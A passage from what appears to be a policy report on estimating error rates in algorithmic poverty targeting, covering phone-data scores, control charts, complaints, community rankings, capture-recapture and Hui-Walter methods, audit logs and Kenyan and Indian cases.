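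A fairer comparison is between the two newly trained models, because the researchers tested both on people left out of the training. The correlation fell from 0.438 in 2018 to 0.318 in 2021. This suggests that phone records had become less informative about wealth. If so, retraining on the same kind of data could not restore the earlier accuracy. One possible reason is that Haitians had moved to apps such as WhatsApp. The phone company can see how much data a subscriber uses on such an app, but not how many people they contact or who called whom.

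The second survey may also have measured wealth less accurately, because interviewers conducted it by phone. And the 505 were not typical of the original participants, because wealthier and more educated people were more likely to stay in the study.

A trial in Togo gives further reason to doubt that phone scores can track changes in people's lives. *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2025) studied randomly assigned cash payments. Surveys found that the money improved food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic status. Predictions from phone data alone mostly showed no significant effect, although similar predictions had identified who was poor before the payments. When the researchers added survey data from after the payments, the predictions gave similar results to the surveys. An earlier version of the paper suggests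 that phone data do not predict short-term changes in wellbeing well among rural people who are all fairly poor. An agency that relied on these scores to monitor a drought might miss it for the same reason.

### Questions that respond to a crisis

The World Bank has studied this problem while estimating national poverty rates between full surveys. Its analysts measure how household traits relate to consumption in an old survey, then use that relationship to estimate consumption for households in a newer, shorter one. Low-income countries carry out full consumption surveys only about once every seven years, according to the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, so they often need such estimates.

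The World Bank researchers compared linear regression with three more flexible methods, including deep learning. All four failed during crises when they relied on traits that change slowly, such as housing, education and possessions. They did much better after the researchers added questions whose answers change quickly, such as whether the family had eaten meat or sugar in the past week.

| | Poverty rate before | Actual rate after | Estimate from slow-moving traits | Linear regression with fast-changing questions |
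|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, after the 2019/20 lockdowns | 18.5% | 21.9% | A fall | 21.2% |
| Afghanistan, 2011/12 to 2016/17 | 38.3% | 54.5% | 34% to 43% | 53.3% |

In a simulated crisis, a model that used slow-changing household traits without a fast-changing question estimated a poverty rate of 46% when the true rate was 84%. The slow-changing traits worked well by themselves in Rwanda, where living standards were improving. A family may buy a radio or improve its roof when it earns more, but it doesn't immediately lose the roof when its income stops.

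These three countries are illustrative. *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks* (Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu, 2026) specifies that the fast-changing questions help only if their relationship with living standards stays stable. If cattle disease makes meat expensive, many families will stop eating it without having become poor, and the poverty estimate will be too high. *Stress Testing Survey to Survey Imputation* (Corral Rodas, Ham and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that when relationships change, large errors can remain even after giving more weight to the kinds of household that have become more common.

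Choosing a model is also difficult without current outcomes. In a World Bank competition, entrants trained models on older surveys and predicted poverty in 2022, after the pandemic. Their models often implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports that nearly half of the entrants chose a final model that was worse than another they had built, because they could check their models only on data from before the pandemic.

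The question about meat is more useful in a separate survey, where the answers do not affect what the family pays, than on the insurer's application form. An applicant who learned that eating meat raised the premium could deny eating it, and an official would find this harder to disprove than a claim not to own a radio.

### A small survey every quarter

An agency can combine home visits, which measure consumption, with phone calls, which are cheaper and give an earlier warning. Suppose that every quarter it sends interviewers to measure consumption in 500 households drawn at random from its register. If 40% qualify for a low premium, the agency can use about 200 of the visits to estimate how often the formula excludes people who qualify. It still has to visit all 500, because it does not know who qualifies until it has measured their consumption.

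*Poverty Monitoring Under Acute Data Constraints* (Lanjouw and Yoshida, 2021) reports that a full survey often takes two or more years from preparation to final poverty estimates. The smaller survey needs far fewer interviews, and an existing team can repeat it with the same questionnaire.

Its cost can be estimated roughly from the cost of phone surveys. *Remote Data Collection Modes* (2020), a review by Innovations for Poverty Action, puts the cost of a completed phone interview with a human interviewer at $11.97. *Measuring welfare when it matters most*, by Bolch, Genoni and Stemmler, cites a finding that phone surveys in Africa cost one-thirtieth as much as face-to-face ones. If that ratio applies to each interview, a visit costs about $360 and each quarterly survey about $180,000, or $720,000 a year. For Kenya's insurer, this would be about six US cents a year for each of its 12.6 million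 principal members in the informal sector.

Phone calls alone would cost much less than the visits but could not replace them. Household consumption is too complex and time-consuming to measure by phone, according to the World Bank's *phone survey methods*. Bolch and colleagues cite a study in Ethiopia in which a phone survey of consumption produced much lower poverty rates than an in-person survey, and people interviewed by phone tired sooner.

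The agency could instead phone 1,000 households a quarter, for about $12,000, and ask whether they had skipped meals, eaten meat or lost work. If the share skipping meals rose from 20% to 30%, the change would be far too large to be due to chance. The agency could then send interviewers to the worst-affected counties without waiting for the next round of visits, although the survey would not show how often the formula was wrong.

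Calls cannot reach families without a phone, and only about two-thirds of people in low-income countries have a mobile phone. People also drop out of repeated phone surveys. IPA's *Panel Attrition* (2021) found that response rates fell from 93% to 85% in Senegal and from 85% to 69% in Tanzania over almost two years.

The evidence on whether dropout distorts the results is mixed. In Haiti, poorer people were more likely to drop out. *Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys* (Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues, 2026) found no significant bias from dropout in more than 200,000 interviews across six African countries. This evidence is much broader, but those surveys ran alongside regular in-person surveys, which an agency might not have. The agency should therefore regularly replace part of its phone sample and use the home visits to check whom the calls are missing.

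### A control chart for exclusion errors

The error rate will vary from quarter to quarter by chance, so the agency needs a rule for deciding when a rise is real. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable if the agency repeats it every quarter, because a 5% risk of a false alarm each time means a 64% chance of at least one in five years.

Factories deal with the same problem using control charts. Suppose the exclusion error rate is normally 40% and each quarterly survey includes 200 households that qualify. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A simple chart signals when a quarter's rate is more than three standard errors above normal, or above 50.4% in this case. This rarely gives a false alarm, but if the true rate rose to 45%, the chart would take nearly four years on average to signal.

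A cumulative sum chart responds sooner because it adds up small increases. Each quarter, the agency subtracts 42.5 from the error rate (in per cent) and adds the result to a running total. The value 42.5 is halfway between the normal rate of 40% and the 45% that the agency wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, the agency resets it to zero. The chart signals drift when the total exceeds 8.

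| Quarter | Wrongly excluded, out of 200 | Exclusion error rate | Rate minus 42.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 41.0% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 77 | 38.5% | −4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 84 | 42.0% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 91 | 45.5% | +3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 87 | 43.5% | +1.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 92 | 46.0% | +3.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 90 | 45.0% | +2.5 | 10.0 (signal) |

No single quarter comes close to 50.4%, but four high quarters in a row are unlikely to occur by chance. With these settings, the chart takes about four quarters on average to detect a rise to 45%, and one or two to detect a rise to 50%. If the true rate stayed at 40%, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 35 years. The agency could set the limit below 8 to get earlier warnings, but it would also get more false alarms.

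If interviewers visit neighbours to save on travel, the chart will need a higher limit or a larger sample.

The normal rate also has to be accurate. One quarter's survey would give it a margin of error of about seven points, so the agency should use at least a year's results, which would reduce the margin to about 3.4 points and cover both harvest and lean seasons. If errors always rise before the harvest, the agency should compare each quarter with the normal rate for that season, or the chart will signal drift every year.

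Gradual ageing of 1.7 points a year would take up to about three years to trigger a signal. An agency that already updates its data and formula every one to three years does not need the chart to detect such ageing. The chart is more useful for unexpected changes, such as a drought or a surge in food prices.

### Finding the cause of a signal

Interviewers should record each household's roof, radio and other traits along with its consumption. The agency can then find out whether old answers or an old formula caused the rise in errors. If the formula wrongly excludes 92 of 200 qualifying households when it uses the answers on the register, the agency can apply the same formula to the new answers from the visits.

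If the number of errors falls to 80, the normal level, families' circumstances have changed and the agency should update its register. If 91 errors remain, new answers are not enough, and the agency should calculate new weights from some of the visited households and test them on the others. The 500 households visited in one quarter may be too few to do this reliably, so the agency might need extra visits in the areas where errors have risen most.

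If the new weights also fail, the questions may no longer distinguish poor households from better-off ones. If a drought is the cause, the agency could charge everyone in the affected area the minimum premium until conditions improve. This would undercharge some better-off households, but poor families would not have to prove that they had lost their harvest.

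## Using complaints and community judgements as evidence

Complaints and neighbours' opinions cost an agency much less than home visits. They can expose errors that no survey would find, but they don't reliably show how common errors are, because both often leave out isolated people.

### How 1,000 wrong refusals become 48 upheld complaints

A wrong refusal appears in an agency's statistics as an upheld complaint only if the person refused notices the decision, learns the reason for it, reaches an office, files a complaint and wins. The table applies invented rates to 1,000 wrong refusals in a town and another 1,000 in a remote district.

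| Step | Town: share who manage it | Town: people left | Remote district: share who manage it | Remote district: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the refusal | 80% | 800 | 50% | 500 |
| Learns the reason | 50% | 400 | 30% | 150 |
| Reaches an office | 60% | 240 | 30% | 45 |
| Files a complaint | 50% | 120 | 40% | 18 |
| Wins | 40% | 48 | 33% | 6 |

None of the town's rates looks disastrous alone, but together they mean that only 4.8% of errors lead to upheld complaints. The remote district has just as many errors but one-eighth as many upheld complaints. Even with 3,000 wrong refusals, the district would produce only 18 upheld complaints, and an official who compared the two totals would send help to the town. Real rates can be far lower, as in robodebt, where Australian tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the errors.

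Poverty makes some of these steps harder, because a trip to a complaints office means missing a day's work. Maritim and colleagues (2026), in *"Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem"*, quote a Kenyan county official who doubted that the poorest could attend means-test assessments, because for them "one day of not working means no food on that day".

Complaints can also rise because an agency explains its decisions better. If the town's agency started telling every refused person the reason, upheld complaints would double to 96 with no increase in errors.

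### What complaints can still reveal

One well-documented complaint can prove that a type of error exists. Bismillah Bee's case showed that Telangana's software could wrongly match Syed Ali with Syed Hyder Ali. The state could then have searched its cancellations for other matches between names that differed by one word and sent visitors to a sample of those families.

Complaints are especially useful for finding rare faults. If a fault affected one in 10,000 of Telangana's 1.9 million cancelled cards, a random sample of 2,700 visits would have only about a 24% chance of including a case. But the fault would have affected 190 families, and one of them might complain.

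Complaints can also point to a local problem, such as a broken scanner or a dishonest dealer. If a ward that normally produces four complaints a month suddenly produces 19, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Comparing the ward with its own past is safer than comparing it with other wards, because the distance to the office and people's ability to read the forms change slowly. Even so, errors may not have increased, because a charity may have started helping people to complain. Staff can find out by phoning some complainants.

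A district with thousands of refusals and no complaints deserves a visit too.

### Complaint boxes in Indonesia

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages that lets us compare complaints with measured errors. The researchers worked with the government to give poor households a one-off payment of about $3. In a third of the villages, chosen at random, officials selected the households with a proxy means test. In another third, residents ranked each other from richest to poorest, and the rest combined the two methods. Interviewers had measured the consumption of a sample of households beforehand.

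The programme covered one neighbourhood in each village, with 54 households on average. The proxy means test made the wrong decision for 30% of households, or about 16 per neighbourhood, and about ten of those were poor households it had left out. Staff posted the list of recipients in places such as food stalls and mosques, with a box and anonymous complaint cards beside it. When they collected the box after at least three days, it held an average of 1.7 complaints. Neighbourhood heads reported receiving an average of 4.3, some of which may have come from the same people. It was very easy to notice mistakes and complain about them, although $3 may not have seemed worth the trouble.

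Where residents had done the ranking, complaints fell by more than 60%, to about 0.6 in the complaint box and 1.7 to the head. Yet the error rate, by the government's measure of poverty, was about three percentage points higher. Someone who judged the two methods by complaints alone would have concluded that ranking was much more accurate.

### How a village ranks its households

In the Indonesian meetings, a facilitator displayed a list of all households and asked residents to correct it. Residents then spent 15 minutes discussing what distinguishes poor households from better-off ones. The facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the richest households and the other for the poorest, and held up two cards with households' names. Residents said which household was better off, and the facilitator placed the cards on the string, then added the remaining cards in the same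 way. At the end, the facilitator read the ranking aloud so that people could object.

Nobody at the meeting knew how many households would be paid, which made it harder to place a friend just below the cutoff. About 45% of households attended, and the ranking took 1.7 hours on average. Accuracy seemed to decline as people tired. The first household ranked was 5.6 percentage points less likely to be misclassified than the last, though this difference could be due to chance.

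The extra three points of error came mostly from households near the poverty line. Among the very poorest, ranking did at least as well as the formula. Residents also had information that the formula did not include, since their opinions helped predict a household's consumption even after Alatas and colleagues controlled for all the formula's variables.

The results seem to differ mainly because residents understood poverty differently. For example, they considered a widow poorer than other people with the same consumption, apparently because they took into account how much a household could earn. Before the experiment, interviewers had privately asked some residents to rank each other. The final lists matched these private rankings much better in the ranking villages (a correlation of about 0.75) than in the formula villages (0.51). The ranking villages' lists also better matched residents'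 assessments of their own poverty.

What counts as an error depends on how the programme defines poverty. If a widow eats reasonably well but her neighbours regard her as poor, including her is an inclusion error under a definition based on consumption, while leaving her out is an exclusion error under one based on the neighbours' judgement. An agency has to choose its definition before it can use a community ranking to test a formula.

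### Three informants in Burkina Faso

A similar disagreement had a much larger effect in Burkina Faso, where the poorest fifth of households in each community could get health insurance at half price. In *Community-Based versus Statistical Targeting of Anti-Poverty Programs*, Hillebrecht, Klonner and colleagues studied the selection in 36 villages and 22 neighbourhoods of a small town in 2009. Each community met to agree on what poverty meant and elected three informants, who separately ranked every household. Households that all three placed in the poorest fifth qualified automatically, but these made up only about 40% of those chosen. The rest came from the informants' other choices.

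In the town, the rankings misclassified 23.8% of households, compared with 22.9% for a proxy means test and 35.4% for random selection. In the villages, the proxy means test misclassified 23.5%, about the same as in the town, but the informants did no better than chance.

The village informants systematically favoured households with old or sick members, and in these villages such households tended to consume more than others with similar possessions and education. In both places, they were also less likely to choose households from an ethnic minority, which suggests some favouritism.

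The comparison somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy. The researchers calculated its results from survey data, so nobody had a chance to hide a motorbike or bribe an enumerator. The rankings also cost far less, at about $2,400 for all 58 communities, whereas the formula would have cost about $84,000 if the government had to collect all the data. In a follow-up, *The dynamics of poverty targeting*, Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere found that the formula's lead had disappeared when they looked at who was poor 12 and 30 months later.

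In *How much do our neighbors really know?*, Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026) found little evidence from Central Java that neighbours are especially good at noticing a sudden misfortune, such as a lost job. An agency should therefore not rely on village rankings to identify the people a drought has hurt.

### Favouritism

To test whether local leaders would favour their relatives, Alatas and colleagues restricted half of the ranking meetings to at most seven people chosen by the neighbourhood head. This did not change the error rate. Compared with the formula, ranking made leaders and their relatives about seven points less likely to be on the list.

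Only $3 was at stake in the original experiment, so cheating may not have been worthwhile. In *Community Targeting at Scale*, Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues examined a later Indonesian trial in which selected families received almost $1,000 over six years, and a national pandemic programme in which villages chose more than 8 million households. In the trial, the households that communities chose were about 10% richer than those a formula would have selected. The gap was 13% in the national programme, compared with 6% in the original experiment. Communities still strongly favoured the poor, and the researchers found no significant bias against people who had moved from other districts.

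Indonesia may be unusual. Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, list studies that found favouritism by local elites in China, Ethiopia, India, Malawi and Tanzania. Favouritism does not necessarily make selection less accurate, because the relatives a chief favours may also be poor, and Trachtman cites evidence from Malawi that favouritism existed without reducing accuracy. Follett and Henderson suggest estimating how much a connection to a leader improves a household's chances, then removing that advantage from its score. This requires a record of who is connected to whom.

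### Kenya's lists of the poorest

Before the Social Health Authority took over, Kenya tried to give free health insurance to a million of its poorest households between 2020 and 2022. Maritim and colleagues interviewed 23 people involved and reviewed official documents. Kenya had planned to select the households with a national formula and have communities check the results. But the formula was not ready in time, and county governments insisted on choosing the households themselves.

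The national government gave each county a quota based on its population and poverty rate. Some counties asked communities to rank households, while others adapted a proxy means test, so a family could count as poor in one county but not in another. One official had to find 28,000 poor households and found only 18,000. Under pressure to fill the quotas, some staff stopped visiting homes and registered people in markets instead. In the second phase, counties received the request for names on 21 December and had 24 hours to reply.

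Counties submitted 1,509,037 households and the insurer registered 882,291, leaving out about 627,000, or 42%. It removed many because they were duplicates, already had insurance or did not match the civil register. Some of these removals were surely right, but a poor family with a misspelled name could also fail the civil register check. Counties heard little about the results and rejected households got no explanation, so few of those households can have got past the second step towards a complaint.

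Even some of the successful households did not know that they were insured. These interviews cannot be used to calculate an error rate. They are also weak evidence against community ranking, since a county that collects names in 24 hours has no time to hold meetings. They do show that a list may barely reflect the prescribed method. An agency that wants to test a formula against a community list should first check that the community actually met to rank households.

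### Reading the records aloud

Villagers can more easily judge whether a payment arrived than how much a neighbour consumes. A social audit asks them about specific entries in official records, such as payments. India's 2005 rural employment law required village assemblies to hold these audits.

Trained auditors, preferably from outside the village, first obtain the records and take them from door to door. They ask each person whether the entries under their name are correct and write down the answers. They then hold a public meeting, which the responsible officials should attend, and read the entries aloud. Anyone can object, and the officials respond. The auditors record what the meeting agrees on and what remains in dispute.

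Suppose a ration shop's log shows that a family bought 25 kg of grain, but the mother says she received 20. Alone, it is her word against the dealer's. If 30 of 40 families separately told the auditors they were about a fifth short, the dealer would find it much harder to blame their memories. The private visits matter because people may not want to accuse a dealer in public when they need grain from him next month.

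The auditors should also read out the names of cardholders with no sales and of people whose cards the state has deleted, and ask who is missing from every list. They may still miss people whom nobody at the meeting knows. At one of the Indonesian ranking meetings, residents could not place 19 of 67 households, all from the same boarding house. The facilitator and some villagers had to visit them afterwards.

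### Estimating the missing from two lists

The overlap between two lists can reveal how many poor households both have missed, just as it can for duplicates on an identity register. Suppose village elders list 600 poor households, a clinic lists 400, and 300 are on both lists. The elders found 75% of the clinic's households, so the estimated total is 600/0.75 = 800. The elders missed a quarter of them and the clinic missed half. In general,

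estimated total = (first list × second list)/overlap

The two lists contain 600 + 400 − 300 = 700 different households, so about 100 are on neither. The margin of error from chance is only about 32 households either way.

The calculation requires that everyone listed is poor and that staff can tell when the same family is on both lists. If staff missed 30 of the 300 matches because names were spelled differently, the estimate would rise from 800 to 889.

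Most importantly, being on one list must not make a household more or less likely to be on the other. If the clinic had asked the elders for names, the overlap might be 360 and the estimate would fall to 667, only 27 more than the 640 households already on the lists. If the clinic had looked for families the elders had missed, the overlap would be small and the estimate far too high. Indonesia's pandemic programme was for households that received no other assistance, so comparing its list with those of older programmes would greatly overestimate the number of poor people.

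### Two imperfect tests in two districts

The overlap method assumes that the lists contain no inclusion errors. Epidemiologists have a method that allows for both kinds of error. *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (Evans, 2022) explains that some medical conditions have no perfect test short of an autopsy. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that using two imperfect tests in two populations can be enough to estimate the accuracy of both tests. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies the method to software.

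Suppose a formula and a village ranking each classify 1,000 households in two districts. These numbers are invented.

| Classified as poor by | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 344 | 128 |
| The formula only | 116 | 92 |
| The ranking only | 216 | 192 |
| Neither | 324 | 588 |

There are six unknowns: the share of households that are poor in each district, and the exclusion and inclusion error rates of each test. (The inclusion error rate here is a share of the households that are not poor.) Each district provides three independent numbers, because the fourth is whatever remains of the 1,000. That makes six equations. For example, the share that both tests classify as poor is

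*θ*(1 − *β*₁)(1 − *β*₂) + (1 − *θ*)*α*₁*α*₂

where *θ* is the share of households that are poor, *β*₁ and *β*₂ are the two exclusion error rates, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the two inclusion error rates. The first part counts poor households that both tests find, and the second counts households that both wrongly accept.

The equations can be solved by hand. The formula classifies 46% of households as poor in District A and 22% in District B, a difference of 0.24. The ranking classifies 56% and 32% as poor, also a difference of 0.24. For each test, this difference equals (*θ*A − *θ*B) × *J*, where *J* = 1 − *α* − *β* measures how well the test separates poor households from others.

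Next, compare how often the tests agree with how often they would agree by chance. In District A, both classify 34.4% as poor, while chance would give 0.46 × 0.56 = 25.8%, so the excess is 0.0864. In District B it is 0.128 − 0.22 × 0.32 = 0.0576. This excess equals *θ*(1 − *θ*) × *J*₁ × *J*₂. Dividing it by the product of the two differences (0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0576) removes both *J*'s:

*θ*A(1 − *θ*A)/(*θ*A − *θ*B)² = 1.5 and *θ*B(1 − *θ*B)/(*θ*A − *θ*B)² = 1

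These two equations give *θ*A = 0.6 and *θ*B = 0.2. (They also allow 0.4 and 0.8, but then both tests would be more likely to accept a rich household than a poor one.) So *J* is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6 for each test. The formula's 46% in District A must equal *α*₁ + 0.6 × 0.6, so its inclusion error rate is 10% and its exclusion error rate is 30%. The same steps give 20% for both of the ranking's error rates, and none of them require measuring any household's consumption.

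The method needs districts with different poverty rates, because equal rates would make the calculation divide by zero. It also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both districts. The rankings in Burkina Faso were useful in town but no better than chance in the villages, so they would break this assumption if one district were urban and the other rural. And if the ranking and the formula reflect different ideas of poverty, it is unclear which idea the resulting poverty rate measures.

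The remaining assumption is that the tests make their mistakes independently. A poor family that the formula misses must be no more likely than other poor families to be missed by the ranking. Slote and Lee suggest checking this with a goodness-of-fit test. With two tests and two districts, however, the method estimates six unknowns from six independent numbers, so wrong estimates can fit the table perfectly.

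### When both sources miss the same people

Suppose each district also has 100 poor migrant households in rented rooms. The formula scores them like better-off households because their rooms have electricity and solid walls. The villagers hardly know them and assume that anyone with a job in town is doing well. So neither test classifies these migrants as poor more often than it does households that aren't poor.

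The table would not change, because the migrants would be among the 400 and 800 households that the method counts as not poor. But the true numbers of poor households would be 700 and 300, not 600 and 200.

| Exclusion error rate | Hui-Walter estimate | True rate, District A | True rate, District B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Ranking | 20% | 29% | 40% |

Adding a third district would not help if migrants there were equally hard to recognise.

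The estimate can be too low if both lists exclude households for the same reason. If the elders list only families with a home in the village, and the clinic registers only people with a local address, both lists could miss the same 200 poor migrant households. The lists would still contain 600 and 400 households, with 300 in common, so the estimate would still be 800. The real total would be 1,000, and the elders would have missed 40% of poor households rather than the estimated 25%.

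To find such a blind spot, the agency needs a source that does not depend on people being known locally. Interviewers could choose a few blocks at random, list every dwelling in them, including rented rooms and workers' huts, and measure the residents' consumption. If the estimate of 800 were right, about 12 or 13 of every 100 poor households they found would be on neither list. With 200 missing migrants, the figure would be about 30.

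## Records, access rights and powers to stop a system

In 2022, officials in Telangana had to visit families to find out whether they had owned cars in 2016, because nobody had checked before the state cancelled their ration cards. An agency launching a new system can avoid this problem by recording how it makes each decision and checking the facts for a sample of people. This can give it a baseline within a year, even without earlier records.

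### What each decision should leave behind

The table shows a log entry for an invented cancellation.

| What to record | Example | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each input and its source | A car, from the vehicle register, with its registration number | Look up the owner |
| Score and threshold | 77, with a threshold of 75 | Find other narrow matches |
| Software version | Version 4 | Find every case that a faulty version decided |
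| Reason | Owns a car | Sample each reason separately |
| Reviewer's action | Accepted after 15 seconds, without a document or visit | Tell a real check from a click |
| Result and date | Card cancelled on 3 March | Visit while the family is still at that address |

The log should cover approvals, refusals and attempts that ended without a decision, such as a failed fingerprint check. When a family updates its answers, the agency should keep the old ones, or nobody will be able to reconstruct the original decision.

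In Kenya, SHA's consultants proposed a replacement formula before the launch. If each premium had a version number, Nduta could find out which formula produced her KSh 650 premium.

A log records only what the agency believed, so it can be complete even if every income in it is wrong. The agency therefore also has to measure some incomes.

### Testing before and after the launch

In a trial run, the software scores real applicants but the scores have no effect on them. Suppose a health insurer scores 900 randomly chosen households and interviewers measure their consumption, while everyone is charged the minimum premium. If 360 of the households qualify for the minimum and the formula would have charged 140 of those more, the insurer learns, before overcharging anyone, that the exclusion error rate is 39%.

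Unlike a trial run, a staged rollout can show how people behave once their answers cost them money and whether officials will defer to the score, if the agency launches the system first in randomly chosen areas. Jharkhand introduced its fingerprint devices this way, but not reconciliation. If it had tried reconciliation in a few sub-districts first, officials could have found the empty shops there before more than a million people lost a month's grain.

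After the launch, the agency can send a small random sample of cases to investigators, who visit the household and decide without seeing the score. With 100,000 applications a year, sampling one in 200 would give 500 cases. If 200 of those households qualify and the software would have refused 70 of them, the exclusion error rate is 35%, give or take about seven percentage points. The investigator decides each case on its facts, so nobody has to receive a loan or benefit at random. The agency has to mark these cases in the log, because mixing them with cases chosen because they looked suspicious would distort the rate.

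### The risk of new records about poor people

These records could also harm the people they describe. Samagra Vedika already gives Telangana what India's 2019 Economic Survey called a "360-Degree view" of people, including their electricity use and criminal history. Amnesty International objects that such surveillance falls mainly on people in poverty, who must accept it or give up support they are entitled to. A detailed log of Bismillah Bee's household might help her contest one cancellation, but another department could use it to justify a later one.

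Sampling reduces this risk, because an agency can estimate an error rate by asking 500 households what they eat instead of asking everyone. A statistics office could hold the answers and promise not to pass them to the benefits agency.

The log has to cover everyone, so the agency has to limit who can read it and for how long. Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* require agencies to replace names with codes once the names are no longer needed and to store the key separately. Agencies must also set a retention schedule and erase or anonymise data when its purpose has lapsed.

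But erasing data too early would destroy the evidence. If Telangana had kept a log but erased it after two years, its visitors could not have used it in 2022. An agency can avoid this by listing later audits among the data's purposes from the start. Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* allows longer retention for statistics and research, and it requires an agency to restrict the use of data it needs as evidence, instead of erasing the data, when someone asks for erasure.

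### What outsiders could learn in Kenya and Telangana

An agency's log is of little use to outsiders who cannot see it. Lighthouse Reports says that Kenya's SHA refused to acknowledge the reporters' request until the Ombudsman stepped in, and then released the formula and the variables but not the weights.

That was enough to estimate the weights, because running the same regression on the same survey gives the same result, barring undisclosed adjustments. The journalists could therefore estimate error rates for poor households and compare groups of them, but they could not confirm the premium of a particular person, such as Nduta, without the real weights.

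SHA has already revealed that owning a radio affects a household's premium, so someone who wants to hide a radio does not need to know its weight. This weakens the argument an agency might make that publishing the weights would help people cheat. At the least, the agency could give the weights to an auditor and show each household how it calculated their premium.

In Telangana, the authorities refused requests for source code and data, saying that the private vendor "had rights" over them. India's Right to Information Act protects commercial secrets unless the public interest warrants disclosure, and Amnesty International says the authorities never considered whether it did.

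Amnesty International then tried to test EntityMatch, the vendor's general product on which Samagra Vedika is based. Journalists had learned through information requests how the state's data were structured, so researchers could fabricate records in the same format. They planned to submit several versions with different numbers of true matches and check whether the software found real duplicates, wrongly excluded eligible families or treated some groups worse than others. Such a test could show whether Syed Ali is more likely than someone with a rarer name to be matched with a stranger. But the software was too expensive, and buying it might have required a confidentiality agreement. After a year's work, Amnesty International published its account without completing the audit.

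It could still explain how such software generally works and why setting the threshold to catch more fraud also means accusing more innocent people, but it could not estimate an error rate. Even a completed test would have left doubts, because the state may use different settings from the general product and the state's records are messier than fabricated ones.

The Kenyan journalists succeeded without any code because a survey had recorded people's actual circumstances. Even all of Samagra Vedika's code would not have shown Amnesty International whether Syed Ali owned a car. Visits to a random sample of families can show how many decisions are wrong, and access to the software helps to explain why.

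Amnesty International found that outside audits had almost always failed when a private company owned the technology. When a government buys software, it still has the bargaining power to prevent this by requiring the vendor to let independent auditors test the version in use.

### Green's proposal for approval in advance

Green proposes requiring agencies to produce this evidence before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would write a report justifying the algorithm and any human oversight it relies on. It could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had reviewed and approved the report. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

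The report would have to show that the algorithm does not violate basic rights, that it is accurate and open to inspection, and that the decision does not depend heavily on individual judgement. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of judgement, Green would leave it to people alone. If the algorithm is trustworthy and little judgement is needed, he would rely mainly on the algorithm. In the mixed cases, people would decide unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

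The human reviewers would need testing too. Green suggests running laboratory experiments with lay people, then with the officials who would do the job, and then monitoring how often officials overrule the algorithm. He found no existing policy that required such tests before adoption. The experiments need cases with known answers, which a country without income records can take from a household survey. SHA could show officers the forms of 200 surveyed households and count how many overcharged families they identify.

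Green's preference for human decisions in doubtful cases is harder to defend where officials have no records either. Before SHA, local leaders in some Kenyan counties put their supporters on the lists for free insurance. A fair comparison would check both the formula and the officials' unaided decisions against the same survey.

Elected bodies can also be poor judges of a system. Members of parliament were among those who influenced the Kenyan lists, and families too poor to attend a means-test assessment are unlikely to attend a public hearing. Democratic approval is therefore a safeguard only if the evidence is public, so that others can challenge it.

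### Whether a poor state can afford it

One objection to requiring records, access rights and powers to stop a system is that poor states lack the staff or time to provide them. Kenya's Hustler Fund had 16 staff for 119 posts, and Togo had to send out cash during a lockdown. Delay also hurts people waiting for a benefit they have never had.

Cost is the weaker part of this objection. Lighthouse Reports puts the cost of the digital overhaul that included SHA's formula at more than KSh 100 billion, or about €668 million. At the rough figure of $360 per visit used earlier, measuring 900 households would cost about $324,000, less than 0.1 per cent of that amount. SHA had also paid IDinsight to evaluate the formula before the launch, but nothing obliged SHA to publish the warning and answer it.

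A shortage of trained people is more serious, since a ministry cannot hire statisticians quickly. It could ask the national statistics office or a university to test the system, or share test methods with neighbouring countries that use similar formulas. A state that cannot spare anyone to test a system will probably also struggle to find staff to handle appeals if the system is faulty.

In an emergency, the government could approve a system for six months and let the approval lapse unless the agency reports the system's error rate. This suits a programme like Togo's, which gave people money they would not otherwise have had. It suits Telangana's cancellations much less, because they took away grain that families already relied on, and the state could have visited a sample of those families first.

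### The law in December 2026

Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises with suitable safeguards. Whoever makes a solely automated decision must tell the person in writing. The person can then ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that is not solely automated. The agency must consider any relevant information the person supplies, and explain in writing what it did and what the result was. SHA's automated line rejected Florence Atieno without giving a reason. If these duties applied to her premium, SHA seems unlikely to have met them.

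The regulations define an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement". An agency might therefore argue that the law does not cover cases where a health promoter like Grace typed in the answers. Even if the law did apply, the reviewer would have no duty to look for evidence about Nduta's earnings, though she could bring her own.

A separate bill would have gone further by requiring impact assessments before use, system documentation, a public register of high-risk systems and a qualified person able to override important decisions, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The digest mentions no test of whether that person would notice errors. A Senate committee rejected the bill in October because it considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate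 Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill.

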